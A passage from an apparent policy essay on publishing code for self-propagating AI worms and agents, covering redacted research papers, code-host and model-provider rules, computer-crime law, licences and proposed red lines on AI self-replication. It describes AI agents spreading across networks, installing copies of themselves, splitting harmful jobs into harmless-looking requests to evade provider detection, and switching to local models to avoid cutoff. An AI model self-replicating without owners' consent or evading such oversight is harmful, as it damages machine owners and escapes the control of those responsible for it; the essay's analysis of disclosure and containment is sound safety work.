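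The difference in agent software matters more to the release decision. Guan and colleagues attribute their worm's success more to the software around the model than to the model itself, so publishing that software would have given attackers the hardest part to get. Palisade used simple or general-purpose agent software that it had not tuned for the task, so its release was probably less dangerous than releasing the Toronto code would have been. Palisade did not make this argument itself.

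### What readers can check without the code

The usual scientific reason for publishing code is reproducibility. When other researchers can run the program themselves, they are more likely to find errors or exaggerated claims. Palisade's readers can repeat its tests or go through the records to see what the agents did, but Toronto's readers can't do either.

They can still check a good deal. For example, the published averages are enough to find a probable error in the worm's success rate. Guan and colleagues report that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network on average, and Goldman therefore wrote that it broke into nearly three-quarters of the machines. But the average was 23.1 machines out of 33, which is 70%. Dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the average number of weaknesses the worm identified, gives 73.8%, so the reported percentage probably has the wrong denominator.

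A careful reader can also reconstruct a fair amount from a redacted paper. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the worm's general operation in his newsletter, *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026). He used the published success rates for finding a weakness, exploiting it and installing a copy to work out that a full attack succeeds about 37% of the time. He suggested that the experiment could also serve as a test for future open-weight models, but other laboratories would need the test network and probably the agent to run it.

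The redactions do prevent readers from checking Guan and colleagues' most interesting scientific claim, that good agent software lets a small model do what earlier evaluations had suggested it could not. The worm installed a working copy on 88% of the machines it had taken over, but it used specialised tools that the team had written in advance. Without a full description of those tools, an outsider can't tell how much of the work was done by the tools rather than the model. If the tools did nearly everything, the result is weaker evidence of what small models can do than it seems.

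Vetted access could settle this, or a few independent researchers could repeat the experiment at Toronto and publish their findings. They would need to run the agent with and without particular tools, but they would not need to leave with a copy of it.

Publishing the code can also make a warning more credible. Companies tend to ignore vague warnings, and earlier evaluations had given them some reason to dismiss small open-weight models. But none of the specialists whom Goldman and Live Science quoted seemed to doubt that the experiments had happened. They doubted whether the agents would succeed against real defences, and rerunning the same code on the same weak targets can't show that. A further experiment with monitoring, firewalls and separate network zones would do more to convince them than a public repository. If readers did doubt the result, the author could invite witnesses, as Fred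 Cohen did for his Univac virus.

### Whether others will build it anyway

Toronto argues for going public partly on the grounds that other people are building similar worms. Some evidence suggests that they can. Palisade published its experiments less than a month before Toronto, and Anthropic published related work in October. Three groups had reached related results in about five months, though all three were experienced research teams. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Hackers’ new weapon could soon hide in your smart home*, reports that Anthropic's warning did not surprise Papernot, but that it was new to him that several cheap devices could run one model between them. The university's statement that attackers are working on such worms in secret is plausible, but it offered no public evidence.

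If others are building such worms, defenders need a warning soon, which is a good reason to publish the findings. It is a much weaker reason to publish the code, because the others may not share theirs. A state that builds a worm in secret has good reason to keep it secret, and a criminal group may want to sell it. Neither makes a working copy available to a bored student, but a public repository does. Shevlane and Dafoe's objection to this argument applies here too.

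If many different worms are coming, publishing one laboratory's code will also probably help defenders less, because they will need protections that work against all of them. Guan and colleagues similarly warn that although defenders could recognise their worm by some of its behaviour, someone else's worm could be designed to avoid that behaviour.

### How long redaction delays a skilled reader

A common objection to redaction is that a skilled attacker will simply fill in the gaps. How much a redaction delays someone depends on how long they would need to rebuild the missing parts, *d*, and how long it will be before somebody else publishes an equivalent, *T*. The delay is whichever is shorter:

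delay = min(*d*, *T*)

Suppose a professional criminal would need four months to rebuild the parts redacted from a published worm, and a hobbyist could never rebuild them. If nobody else publishes an equivalent for a year, the redaction delays the professional by four months and the hobbyist by a year. If somebody publishes one after two months, the redaction delays both by two months. It doesn't delay a state agency that already has such a worm.

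Redaction therefore works best against people with less skill, and it depends on other authors' restraint. For example, the people who re-created GPT-2 needed skill and a lot of computing power, but once they published their version, people with neither could download it.

Some redactions also cause more delay than others. The name of the Toronto team's model is probably the least useful thing to withhold, since anyone able to build the rest of the worm could try several models. Withholding it also prevents other researchers from checking whether newer models are more dangerous than the one the team used. The agent software should take much longer to replace. But no redaction can hide the main finding, that a small model is enough if the software around it is good, and a skilled reader can already tell from this where to put their effort.

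Stronger models will probably shorten the delay that redacting a paper creates, because they can write more of the missing software. Rebuilding the program from a redacted paper should still take longer than the half hour or so Claude Mythos needed to turn a Windows patch into a proof of concept. A patch shows exactly which code changed, while someone working from the paper has to design and test a whole program. An author who expects redaction to delay rebuilding by a year should estimate how long the work would take with the models available at the end of that year.

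A delay does little good unless defenders use the time. Survey respondents had the same worry about giving defenders a four-month head start with a powerful model. Toronto's test network would help, because security companies could test their own defences on it, but the team has tied the network's release to formal publication. Attackers can already start work from the preprint. The network contains no worm, so unless it reveals something sensitive about the agent, it would be better to release it with the preprint while peer review continues.

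### What security conferences ask of authors

Leading security conferences usually require researchers to justify these choices in writing. Guan and colleagues cited USENIX Security's rules and put a statement before their introduction. It identifies whom the research affects, sets out the likely benefits and harms, lists what the team did to reduce the harms, and explains why the team went ahead.

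Since 2025, USENIX Security has also expected authors to share their code and data by default and to explain anything they hold back. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, another leading conference, has advised in recent calls for papers that telling vendors about a vulnerability 45 to 90 days before publication is consistent with an author's ethical duties. It also has a committee that examines papers that raise ethical concerns.

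These rules require authors to give reasons, but they don't appear to specify which parts of a self-propagating program to withhold. Sharing everything by default suits most security research, but for a worm it could push authors to release too much, particularly if they fear reviewers will mark them down for missing code. A conference could remove that pressure by sending one or two reviewers to watch the program run on the authors' isolated machines and accepting the reviewers' report in place of a public copy.

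Guan and colleagues want the field to go further by having independent experts review the containment of such experiments separately from the science, with minimum requirements for isolation, monitoring and kill switches. They also want common criteria for deciding what to redact, which could draw on the review of dangerous research in biology and on coordinated disclosure. Common criteria would make it easier to compare teams' redactions, and an author who withheld code could cite a rule instead of appearing secretive.

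But conference rules apply only to people who submit papers. Palisade put its study and code on GitHub, so no reviewer had to approve the release.

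## What code hosts, service providers and the law allow

GitHub didn't have to approve Palisade's release either, because it doesn't review code before people post it. But its rules allow it to restrict a repository later. Package registries, cloud companies and model providers have their own rules, which differ a good deal on worms. Criminal law mainly punishes people who run a worm on other people's machines, but in some countries it also covers writing or publishing one for a criminal purpose.

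### GitHub's rule and the ProxyLogon dispute

GitHub's current rule depends more on how people use the site than on what their code could do. GitHub bans using its platform "in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harms", such as downtime or loss of data. Banned uses include delivering malicious programs and managing the servers that control infected machines. The rule also permits code for research into malware and exploits, even if someone could misuse it, and GitHub assumes by default that people publish such code with good intentions.

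A researcher can therefore post a worm's source code on GitHub, but nobody may use GitHub to supply a worm that is attacking people. This distinction is awkward to apply to agents, because many of them install copies of themselves by downloading a framework from GitHub. The download is an ordinary installation on the owner's server, but on a stranger's server it makes GitHub part of an intrusion that the framework's author may know nothing about.

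GitHub may restrict research code in "rare cases of very widespread abuse", to disrupt an attack that is using the site to distribute the code. It usually requires visitors to log in to see the code, and removes it only as a last resort. Restrictions are temporary where feasible, and GitHub does not aim to purge every copy from the site.

This wording came out of a dispute in 2021. In early March, Microsoft announced that a Chinese hacking group was exploiting four flaws in Exchange, its email-server software, including one that became known as ProxyLogon. Attackers broke into at least 30,000 servers in the United States alone. On 10 March, the security researcher Nguyen Jang posted a proof of concept on GitHub that combined two of the flaws, and GitHub took it down within hours. Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on GitHub* quotes GitHub's explanation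 that the code was for a "recently disclosed vulnerability that is being actively exploited".

Some researchers accused GitHub, which Microsoft owns, of a double standard, saying it left up exploits for other companies' patched products. Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* includes a reply from Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry. He said he had seen GitHub remove code aimed at other companies' software too, and he doubted that Microsoft was involved.

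The other argument was about whether the code did more good than harm. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, said a published exploit can give organisations the incentive they need to install a patch. Other analysts said some small organisations can't patch quickly however strong the incentive. In CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*, Matt Graeber of the security company Red Canary suggested, as a compromise, studying the exploit privately and publishing defensive advice based on it. Jang told Vice that he accepted the removal. He had wanted to warn people to patch, and he said his code needed some changes before it would work.

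The removal probably delayed few attackers. Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit for critical Microsoft Exchange* (2021) reported that the code was still available on other sites, including GitLab. The removal mainly affected GitHub's own policy. In April, GitHub's *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021) proposed to separate actively harmful content from "at-rest code in support of security research". After a month of public comment, GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) announced that the policy would explicitly permit dual-use research, define technical harm and include a right of appeal.

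GitHub would find it harder to justify removing Jang's code today, because its current rule is about attackers fetching code from GitHub. At the time, GitHub said that attackers were exploiting the flaw, but not that they were fetching Jang's copy from its site. Palisade's repository seems to be well within the rule. GitHub removed TeamPCP's Shai-Hulud repositories, which broke the rule because criminals had posted them to recruit more attackers. An author who wants to avoid a mistaken removal can follow GitHub's advice to describe any harmful content in the README and name a contact for complaints.

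### How other services treat worms

GitHub owns the npm registry, which supplies packages to JavaScript programmers, but applies a stricter rule there than on GitHub itself. The npm terms (npm, 2022) ban computer worms, including "content submitted for research purposes", but allow tools designed and documented for security research. The stricter rule makes sense because programs often download and run npm packages automatically, including packages that no person chose. Worm code that sits unused in a GitHub repository could start running on thousands of machines if someone put it in a package.

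In July 2026, npm (2026) added a policy for legitimate packages that automatic scanners could mistake for malware. The maintainer must label the package as dual-use and include a file explaining what it does and why. The label does not make a worm acceptable. Later versions must keep the label unless npm's staff agree to remove it. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), npm also scans new packages before anyone can install them, which typically takes about five minutes, and may hold or block any it flags. Few other checks in this field take place before publication.

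Hugging Face hosts AI models and small applications. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a record of its content policy from May 2026, quotes a ban on content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". The word "generate" could cover an agent that contains no exploits but writes them when it runs. The clause makes no exception for research, so a researcher would be wise to ask Hugging Face before posting a worm's code there. The policy also bans using Tor and similar tools to get around its restrictions, which would apply to an agent that tried to hide on a Hugging Face server.

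Cloud companies are more concerned with what their customers' servers do to other people. Amazon's AWS (2021) forbids using its services to violate the security, integrity or availability of any network or device, but does not mention worms. Google Cloud bans distributing worms. DigitalOcean's *Acceptable Use Policy* lists them among "Harmful Software" that may damage or interfere with a computer system. Renting a server doesn't necessarily include permission to run a worm on it, so an author who tests one there, as Palisade did, should get the host's agreement first.

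Model providers can object earlier, when someone asks a model to help build or run the worm. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas, bans creating malware and "automated tools designed to compromise multiple systems at scale without authorization". The policy allows security research on systems the researcher owns or has permission to test. On its face, it would allow an experiment like Toronto's on a closed network.

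The model might still refuse to help. Anthropic says the safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which are separate AI systems that screen requests, should block worms and "self-spreading mechanisms". The classifiers can't easily tell whether the person asking owns the machines. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers researchers hindered by these safeguards three levels of vetted access to other Claude models. The middle level covers penetration testing and developing offensive tools, and is open only to organisations, for up to 75 people each. A company's own testing team must show evidence of its experience and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

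The University of Toronto could use much of this for its own vetted access, which it has not yet opened. The exception is Anthropic's right to narrow or withdraw access, which works because the model stays on computers Anthropic controls or supervises. The university can't take back a worm's source code once an applicant has it.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid compromising another person's system, "including malicious or abusive cyber activity", and users who break the rules may lose access. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* invites security professionals to apply to use the company's most capable models for dual-use work, subject to extra checks on their identity and purpose. OpenAI concedes that these checks won't prevent all misuse.

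| Service | What it forbids | Allowance for research |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Using the site to support an attack | Allows research code, including malware |
| npm | Worms and other malware in packages | None for worms, but allows declared security tools |
| Hugging Face | Content that tries to transmit or generate malicious code | None in the clause |
| AWS | Violating the security of any system | None in the policy |
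| Anthropic | Creating malware or tools for unauthorised mass compromise | Allows authorised research and offers vetted access |
| OpenAI | Malicious or abusive cyber activity | Offers vetted access |

None of these rules bans an agent from starting copies of itself on machines whose owners agree. But Anthropic forbids automated account creation, and Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids using agents to manage multiple accounts to evade detection. An agent like Automaton would break the ban on automated account creation if it opened a new Anthropic account for each child, even if it paid for everything honestly.

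### Who can still act after release

Removing a repository leaves its forks in circulation, as happened with Shai-Hulud. Under npm's terms, an open-source licence may continue after npm deletes a package, so other people may still have the right to share it. Once copies are circulating, the companies that supply an agent's machine, model and money have the best chance of stopping it.

A cloud company first has to notice the agent, which looks much like any other small web application if it isn't attacking anyone. The company could look for servers that make frequent calls to model providers, but many legitimate businesses run such servers too. An abuse report from someone the agent has harmed is easier to act on, though by then the agent may have started copies elsewhere. At least one project has advertised hosting spread across many people's computers, with no company in charge. If such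 a service worked, there would be no single host to contact.

A model provider can cut off every copy that uses its model, wherever they run, but it first has to recognise the agent's requests. An agent can disguise a harmful job by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. Someone who forks the code can also switch it to a local open-weight model before first running it, and the provider then can't cut it off.

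Circle, which issues the dollar-backed cryptocurrency USDC, can freeze the tokens an agent holds at a particular address. Nobody can freeze bitcoin this way, although an exchange can refuse to convert it. Payment controls do not stop a worm that runs on stolen computing power.

The police can sometimes act when companies can't. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over servers that controlled Emotet, a long-running family of malware, and later used them to remove it from infected machines. Emotet was spreading again by November. A self-propagating agent may have no central server to seize, and the police would then have to find its copies one at a time.

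### Running a worm without permission

The law is clearest about running a worm on machines without their owners' consent. In the United States, the main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and the Morris worm led to the first important appeal under it. At the time, the Act punished anyone who intentionally gained unauthorised access to certain computers and caused losses of at least $1,000 by doing so. Robert Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the losses as well as the access. In 1991 the Second Circuit held that intending the access was enough.

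Morris also argued that he had accounts on some of the affected computers, so he had at most exceeded his permission. The court answered that he had used a mail program and a directory program in ways unrelated to their intended function, and that his worm had guessed passwords to enter machines where he had no account. He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

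Congress has since rewritten the provision. The most serious offence it now contains is knowingly transmitting a program and intentionally causing damage without authorisation. Two lesser offences cover intentional unauthorised access that causes damage. One requires that the person was reckless about the damage. The other, which is closest to the Morris case, requires no particular state of mind about the damage but does require some loss. An author whose worm spreads further than planned therefore can't rely on having meant no harm.

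An agent that escapes from a closed laboratory is a harder case. Morris meant his worm to enter strangers' machines, but a careful researcher means the agent to stay inside. These provisions seem not to apply to someone who didn't intend to gain access or cause damage, though victims might still sue for negligence. The researcher's legal position would get worse the longer they knowingly left the escaped agent running.

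Good intentions don't excuse a benign worm either, because its author still intends to enter other people's machines. A court can authorise something similar. In April 2021, a month after the ProxyLogon dispute, the FBI obtained a federal court's permission to remove back doors that attackers had left on hundreds of Exchange servers in the United States, though it did not patch the servers. The FBI acted as the fire brigade that one of Schneier's readers had imagined, but it needed a judge's approval.

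Since May 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research designed to avoid harm. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or private litigants, and a researcher who released a worm onto the internet would struggle to show that the release was designed to avoid harm. Testing a worm on one's own closed network doesn't need the policy's protection, because it involves no unauthorised access.

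### Writing and publishing a worm

#### Offences based on purpose

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime, calls on countries to make it a crime to produce or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access. The offence applies only if the person acts without right and intends someone to use the program for such an offence. The article expressly excludes programs for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system. Countries may opt out of most of the article, and the United States did so for programs designed mainly to damage data or disrupt systems.

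In Britain, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make or supply a program intending it to be used for computer crime. Supplying one is also an offence if the person believes it "is likely to be used" that way, even if they hope it won't be. The maximum sentence is two years.

This second offence is the main concern for a well-meaning publisher in Britain. An author who expects defenders to use a worm, and thinks misuse is possible but not likely, probably does not commit it. But if the author publishes the code after writing in an ethics statement that criminals will almost certainly run it, the statement would be evidence of the belief that section 3A requires. Guidance for prosecutors lists, among other factors, whether the author developed the program solely for crime and whether people widely use it for legitimate purposes. A new worm has no record of legitimate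 use, so how the author releases it would matter more.

Article 168-2 of Japan's Penal Code, added in 2011, makes it a crime to create or provide a computer virus, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. The program must give improper instructions that make a computer act against its user's intentions. Its author must also lack a legitimate reason and intend it to run on another person's computer. A closed experiment with the consent of the computers' owners should fall outside the offence.

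Japan's Supreme Court narrowed the offence in January 2022. A web designer had put a program on his site that used visitors' computers to earn cryptocurrency without telling them. The court agreed that the program acted against the visitors' intentions, but acquitted him because it affected their machines only slightly and was not improper enough to meet the definition of the offence. Police and two lower courts had spent almost four years on the case by then, so an author who has broken no law can still face a long investigation and trial.

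US federal law has no general offence of writing or publishing a worm, so prosecutors have to connect the author with somebody's crime. Taylor Huddleston wrote and sold NanoCore, a program for controlling other people's computers remotely. He pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting intrusions and received 33 months in prison in 2018, although he had not carried out the intrusions himself. He had advertised the program on a hacking forum and admitted that he intended customers to use it maliciously. An author who posts a research worm with warnings and has no contact with its users is in a very different position.

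| | United States (federal law) | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a worm | No general offence | Crime if the author intends criminal use | Crime if the author lacks a legitimate reason and means it to run on others' computers |
| Publishing it | Crime if it amounts to knowingly helping an offence | Crime if the publisher intends criminal use or believes it likely | Crime on the same conditions as writing |
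| Running it on strangers' machines | Crime | Crime | Crime |

Victims could also sue the author. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims claim damages, but it rules out claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. A company harmed by a fork of a published agent would therefore need another legal basis, such as state negligence law. It would have to show that the author owed it a duty of care and was still legally responsible even though a stranger chose to run the fork.

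#### Code as speech

An American author can also invoke the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online despite export rules. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A Ninth Circuit panel had earlier reached a similar result in *Bernstein*, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never issued a replacement.

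The government can still restrict code that the First Amendment protects. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a magazine had posted a program that removed copy protection from DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down. A computer can carry out a program almost immediately, with little human thought in between, and the court held that the government may regulate what a program does more freely than the ideas it expresses.

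This reasoning would protect a redacted paper much more strongly than a finished worm. It offers less guidance on an agent's instruction files, which a reader can learn from and argue with but which also make a program act. A court that followed *Corley* would probably ask how much a person must do between reading the text and causing harm. It would be sensible for an author to ask the same question before publishing.

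#### Export controls

Export law applies to some hacking tools even when nobody has committed a crime. Since 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries, has listed software designed to generate, deliver or control "intrusion software". The term roughly means code that evades a computer's defences to take data or change how programs run. A worm that writes its own attacks could fall into this category. Researchers complained that the rules would stop them from reporting flaws to foreign companies. In 2017 the members exempted technical information shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The United States adopted these exemptions in rules that took effect in March 2022, along with a licence exception for many other cybersecurity exports.

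US export rules generally do not apply to software that its author has published without restrictions. They can apply when the author shows unpublished source code to a foreign colleague, even one in the same building. Putting a worm on GitHub may therefore need no export licence, while giving it privately to a vetted laboratory abroad may require the author to check the recipient and find an exception that applies. Public release is more dangerous than private sharing even though the export rules make it simpler, so authors should not take the lack of an export problem as a sign that public release is safe.

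### What newer rules on AI and software reach

Recent AI laws mostly regulate the companies that make powerful models. The European Union's AI Act mentions self-replication only in recital 110, part of the introduction that explains the Act's purpose. The recital lists models "making copies of themselves" among the risks that the most capable general-purpose models could pose. Article 55 requires the makers of such models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The article places no duty on a programmer who writes an agent framework around somebody else's model.

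The Act also largely exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption does not cover systems with a high-risk or prohibited use, or one that triggers certain duties to inform the public. Recital 103 suggests that developers lose the exemption if they make money from the software, including through a related platform. Conway Research gives Automaton away but sells the cloud service it runs on, so the company could not safely assume the exemption applies. Even without the exemption, the Act does not forbid an agent to copy itself.

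The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies more directly, because it covers software in general. Companies that sell software in Europe will have to ship it with secure default settings and without known exploitable flaws from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. A framework that left its sandbox off, as OpenClaw did, could break the rule on default settings if a company sold it.

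The Cyber Resilience Act covers free software only when someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. Foundations and similar bodies that support free software for commercial use have lighter duties and face no fines under the Act. A researcher who posts a worm without charging for it is outside the Act, so a company selling a fairly safe agent has more duties under the Act than an individual giving away a dangerous one.

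Two American states have also passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including a model evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but generally requires reports within 72 hours. SB 53 applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. It therefore does not cover someone who only writes a self-propagating agent that calls such a model.

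### Restrictions in a licence

An author who publishes anyway might try to control the code through its licence. Automaton's MIT licence can't do this because it permits any use. It does disclaim liability, but the disclaimer binds only people who accept the licence, which the owner of an infected machine has not done. The Open Source Initiative's definition bars open-source licences from excluding particular uses. An author who wants to forbid unauthorised copying therefore needs another kind of licence, such as the Responsible AI Licenses, which list forbidden uses.

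American courts will enforce some restrictions of this kind through copyright law. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a company had copied free software for model railways without following the licence's conditions, and the Federal Circuit held that this could infringe copyright. The Ninth Circuit set a limit in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), where players of an online game had broken its terms by using a program that played for them. It held that the players had broken a contract but not infringed copyright, because the forbidden conduct did not involve copying or any other act that copyright law restricts.

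Licence restrictions can be easier to enforce for self-propagating code than for other software, because the code copies itself. A licence can permit copying only onto machines whose owners have agreed. Someone who let the agent spread to strangers' machines would then be making unlicensed copies, and a court could more easily treat each one as copyright infringement. A court may treat a ban on using the agent for harm as a mere promise, because it restricts the purpose of use rather than copying.

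The author would still have to identify that person, pay for a lawsuit and own the copyright. The author might not own it if an AI model wrote most of the code, since US courts and the Copyright Office require a human author. The author also can't withdraw permission already given under an earlier MIT release.

The restriction could be useful against companies and careless hobbyists who can be found, though it wouldn't deter criminals. It could also give the author grounds to send a code host a copyright takedown notice when a fork removes the limits on copying, and hosts in the United States usually act on valid notices to protect themselves from liability. An author who vets recipients can also have each one sign a contract that forbids sharing the code, names the machines it may run on and requires them to report leaks.

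## Proposed norms applied to three example releases

The law leaves many well-meaning authors free to publish self-propagating code, so what they publish depends largely on norms, the rules a community expects its members to follow even when no court would enforce them. The main proposed norms are to never publish working replicators, to publish everything by default, to decide what to publish based on how well people can control the copies, and to forbid AI systems from copying themselves without human approval.

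### Never publish working replicators

Antivirus professionals have traditionally held that nobody should publish a working virus or worm. An author can't take the code back once it is public, a careless reader may run it, and defenders can learn what they need from a description or a privately shared sample.

The profession's written rules cover creating malware as well as publishing it. AMTSO's *The Fundamental Principles of Testing* (2018), which the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization first adopted in 2008, tells testers not to create new malware. AVAR's *Rules And Guidelines*, the code of an association of Asian antivirus researchers, lets members create, release or exchange viruses, but only for research and analysis.

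Antivirus specialists have never fully agreed about creating malware for testing. AMTSO's *Issues Involved in the “Creation” of Samples for Testing* (2016) presents the arguments as a debate. One side argues that testers must write a sample themselves to be sure it is new to a product. The other replies that real malware is plentiful, with more than 45,000 unique samples a day in 2009, and that invented samples may not resemble it. Both sides agree that nobody should publicly disclose a sample that uses a new technique, because malware authors could learn from it.

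#### The University of Calgary's virus-writing course

The best-known dispute over this rule began in May 2003, when the University of Calgary announced a course in which students would write viruses and worms. John Aycock, who designed the course, argued that a professional who wants to stop viruses should be able to write one. Two associations of antivirus professionals, AVIEN and AVIEWS, called on the university to reconsider. In their statement, which appears in Help Net Security's *AVIEN Reaction on Computer Viruses University Course*, they argued that students could instead dissect existing viruses, or write safe programs that demonstrate how an infection gets in "without building in the reproductive sequences".

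The university refused to drop the course. It replied that anyone who understands viruses well enough to stop them could also write them. In Help Net Security's *Virus Writing Serves No Educational Purpose*, the associations answered that their members fought viruses every day and had never needed to write one. IT World Canada reported that the head of the antivirus company Sophos said virus writers need not apply for jobs there. More than 160 people in the industry signed a public letter against the course.

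Aycock and his head of department took the risk of an escape seriously. *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory* (Aycock and Barker, 2004) describes a brick-walled room with no working network ports, two cameras and an alarm on the door. Students worked in pairs, and a machine would not run unless both partners had logged in. Students spent about a fifth of the course on law and ethics before they could enter the room, and signed a contract covering any code they wrote there. Outside reviewers checked the plans and persuaded the university not to let students bring in disks. But the plan for responding to an escape was weak. It covered only the forensic investigation, and Aycock and Barker were not sure they could reach the right people at antivirus companies in time.

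Five years later, Ford and Allen (2008), in *Malware teaching considered harmful?*, found no sign that the course or its students had caused immediate damage, but they still thought the risks of such courses outweighed the benefits. Their own students at the Florida Institute of Technology learned from harmless programs and simulations, and did well in exams. Nobody seems to have compared the two teaching methods directly.

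The Calgary course is some evidence that people can write replicators safely in a well-run laboratory. It does not support publishing them, because the students' code was never supposed to leave the laboratory. Although Aycock broke the profession's rule against creating viruses, he still followed its rule against releasing them.

The associations' best argument was that students already had more than 70,000 existing viruses to study. That argument is much weaker for AI-driven worms, since researchers have few, if any, specimens from real outbreaks. If nobody may build one in a laboratory, defenders will first study one during an attack. The rule therefore makes more sense today as a ban on publishing replicators than on building them.

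### Openness by default

Supporters of openness want authors to publish their code unless they can name a specific harm that withholding it would prevent. They argue that secrecy lets a few people decide what everyone else may check, and that an author who is wrong about the danger may never find out. Advocates of full disclosure of software flaws reason similarly, and USENIX Security's rule on sharing code is a mild version of the same position.

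Schneier (2007), in *Teaching Viruses and Worms*, defended openness in education and praised a malware course at Sonoma State University. He noted that no malware had escaped from the course, but also that no student had written a virus as a class project. The course is therefore weak evidence about what happens when students do.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) proposes a more demanding norm for advanced AI, including systems that could replicate themselves. It would require reproducible builds, which let anyone rebuild a program from its published source and confirm that the result matches the original. This could make an agent framework safer, because customers could check that the program they installed contains the same limits on self-replication as the published source. But the same requirement would let anyone build a working copy of a worm.

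The paper also identifies a problem with using a licence to control code. A capable AI assistant can rewrite licensed software as new code that does the same job, and whoever asked for the rewrite can release it under any licence. Someone could remove a ban on unauthorised copying this way in an afternoon.

### Grading a release by its properties

A third approach lets authors publish more when people keep more control over the copies. An author could release an agent that copies itself only with the machine owner's agreement and that one person can stop, but would not release one that enters machines without permission. Bontchev took this approach in 1994 in his conditions for an acceptable replicator.

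The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, quoted in *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, call for "strict safety and control measures" on AI designed to replicate itself, but not for a ban. Many AI researchers endorsed the principles, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* includes ten principles for managing agents. Several match properties that a reviewer of self-propagating code would check, including least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), traceable identity, interruptibility and human oversight. These ten principles cover how organisations build and run agents, so an author deciding whether to publish must also ask whether the properties would remain in other people's copies.

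The 2026 proposals closest to a release rule for agent code come from researchers who built worms. *AgentWorm* (2026) urges others to experiment in isolated environments, disclose responsibly and prioritise defence over offence. Guan and colleagues want shared standards for redaction and for giving vetted researchers access. Both proposals suit laboratories better than companies whose product is a self-copying agent. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay about agents that copy only their identity files, asks the organisations that would have to deal with such agents to plan a response.

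### A red line on the behaviour itself

A red line is a limit nobody may cross, whatever the benefit. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) holds that AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The limit covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, senior Chinese officials who met the scientists expressed enthusiasm.

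The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it. The call doesn't endorse any particular red line, but its organisers give examples. One would prohibit AI systems capable of replicating without explicit human authorisation. Another, closer to a rule about publication, would prohibit the uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

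The case for a red line is that some failures can't be undone. If copies spread beyond anyone's control, a government can't correct its mistake by changing the rules later. Rival countries may also find it easier to agree on a few clear prohibitions than on detailed rules.

The Beijing statement's line on replication, however, requires only human approval, without specifying whose. A criminal who starts a worm has approved its copying, although the owners of the infected machines have not. A separate line against damaging cyberattacks would cover many such worms. The World Economic Forum (2025) lists "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a red line, which also leaves unclear whose permission counts. For a release decision, the machine owner's permission is the more useful test.

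The words "be able to" are also a problem because they prohibit an ability even if nobody uses it. The signatories listed in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* include the founder of Zhipu AI, and the company, now called Z.ai, also signed the Global Call. Its open-weight model GLM-5.2 completed Anthropic's simulated worm test. Anyone can download the model and tell it to copy itself, although the test doesn't prove that it would do so without approval. On a strict reading, Z.ai may already have released a model that crosses the red line it supports.

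### Three invented releases

The three releases below and their test results are invented. They show how the seven questions lead to a decision and which facts matter most.

#### Tenant, a framework for rented machines

Tenant is an agent framework that a small company wants to publish. Its agents research products for online shops. When an agent has too much work, it starts copies of itself on machines the customer rents, and all of them call a hosted model through the customer's account.

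As shipped, Tenant has reassuring properties. The customer has agreed to the copying, pays for it and can stop every copy by closing the account. The agents can edit their notes but not their code. A reviewer also has to consider the easiest changes someone could make to the release. A stranger could connect Tenant to another host and a local model within a day.

The company can contain its own copies of Tenant because its hosting account allows no more than ten machines. Other users won't have that limit, so Tenant comes with an empty list of permitted machines and doesn't copy itself until the user adds some. Since no copy enters a machine without permission, the company doesn't have to justify an intrusion by pointing to Tenant's useful purpose. It should still explain why an ordinary autoscaler wouldn't be enough.

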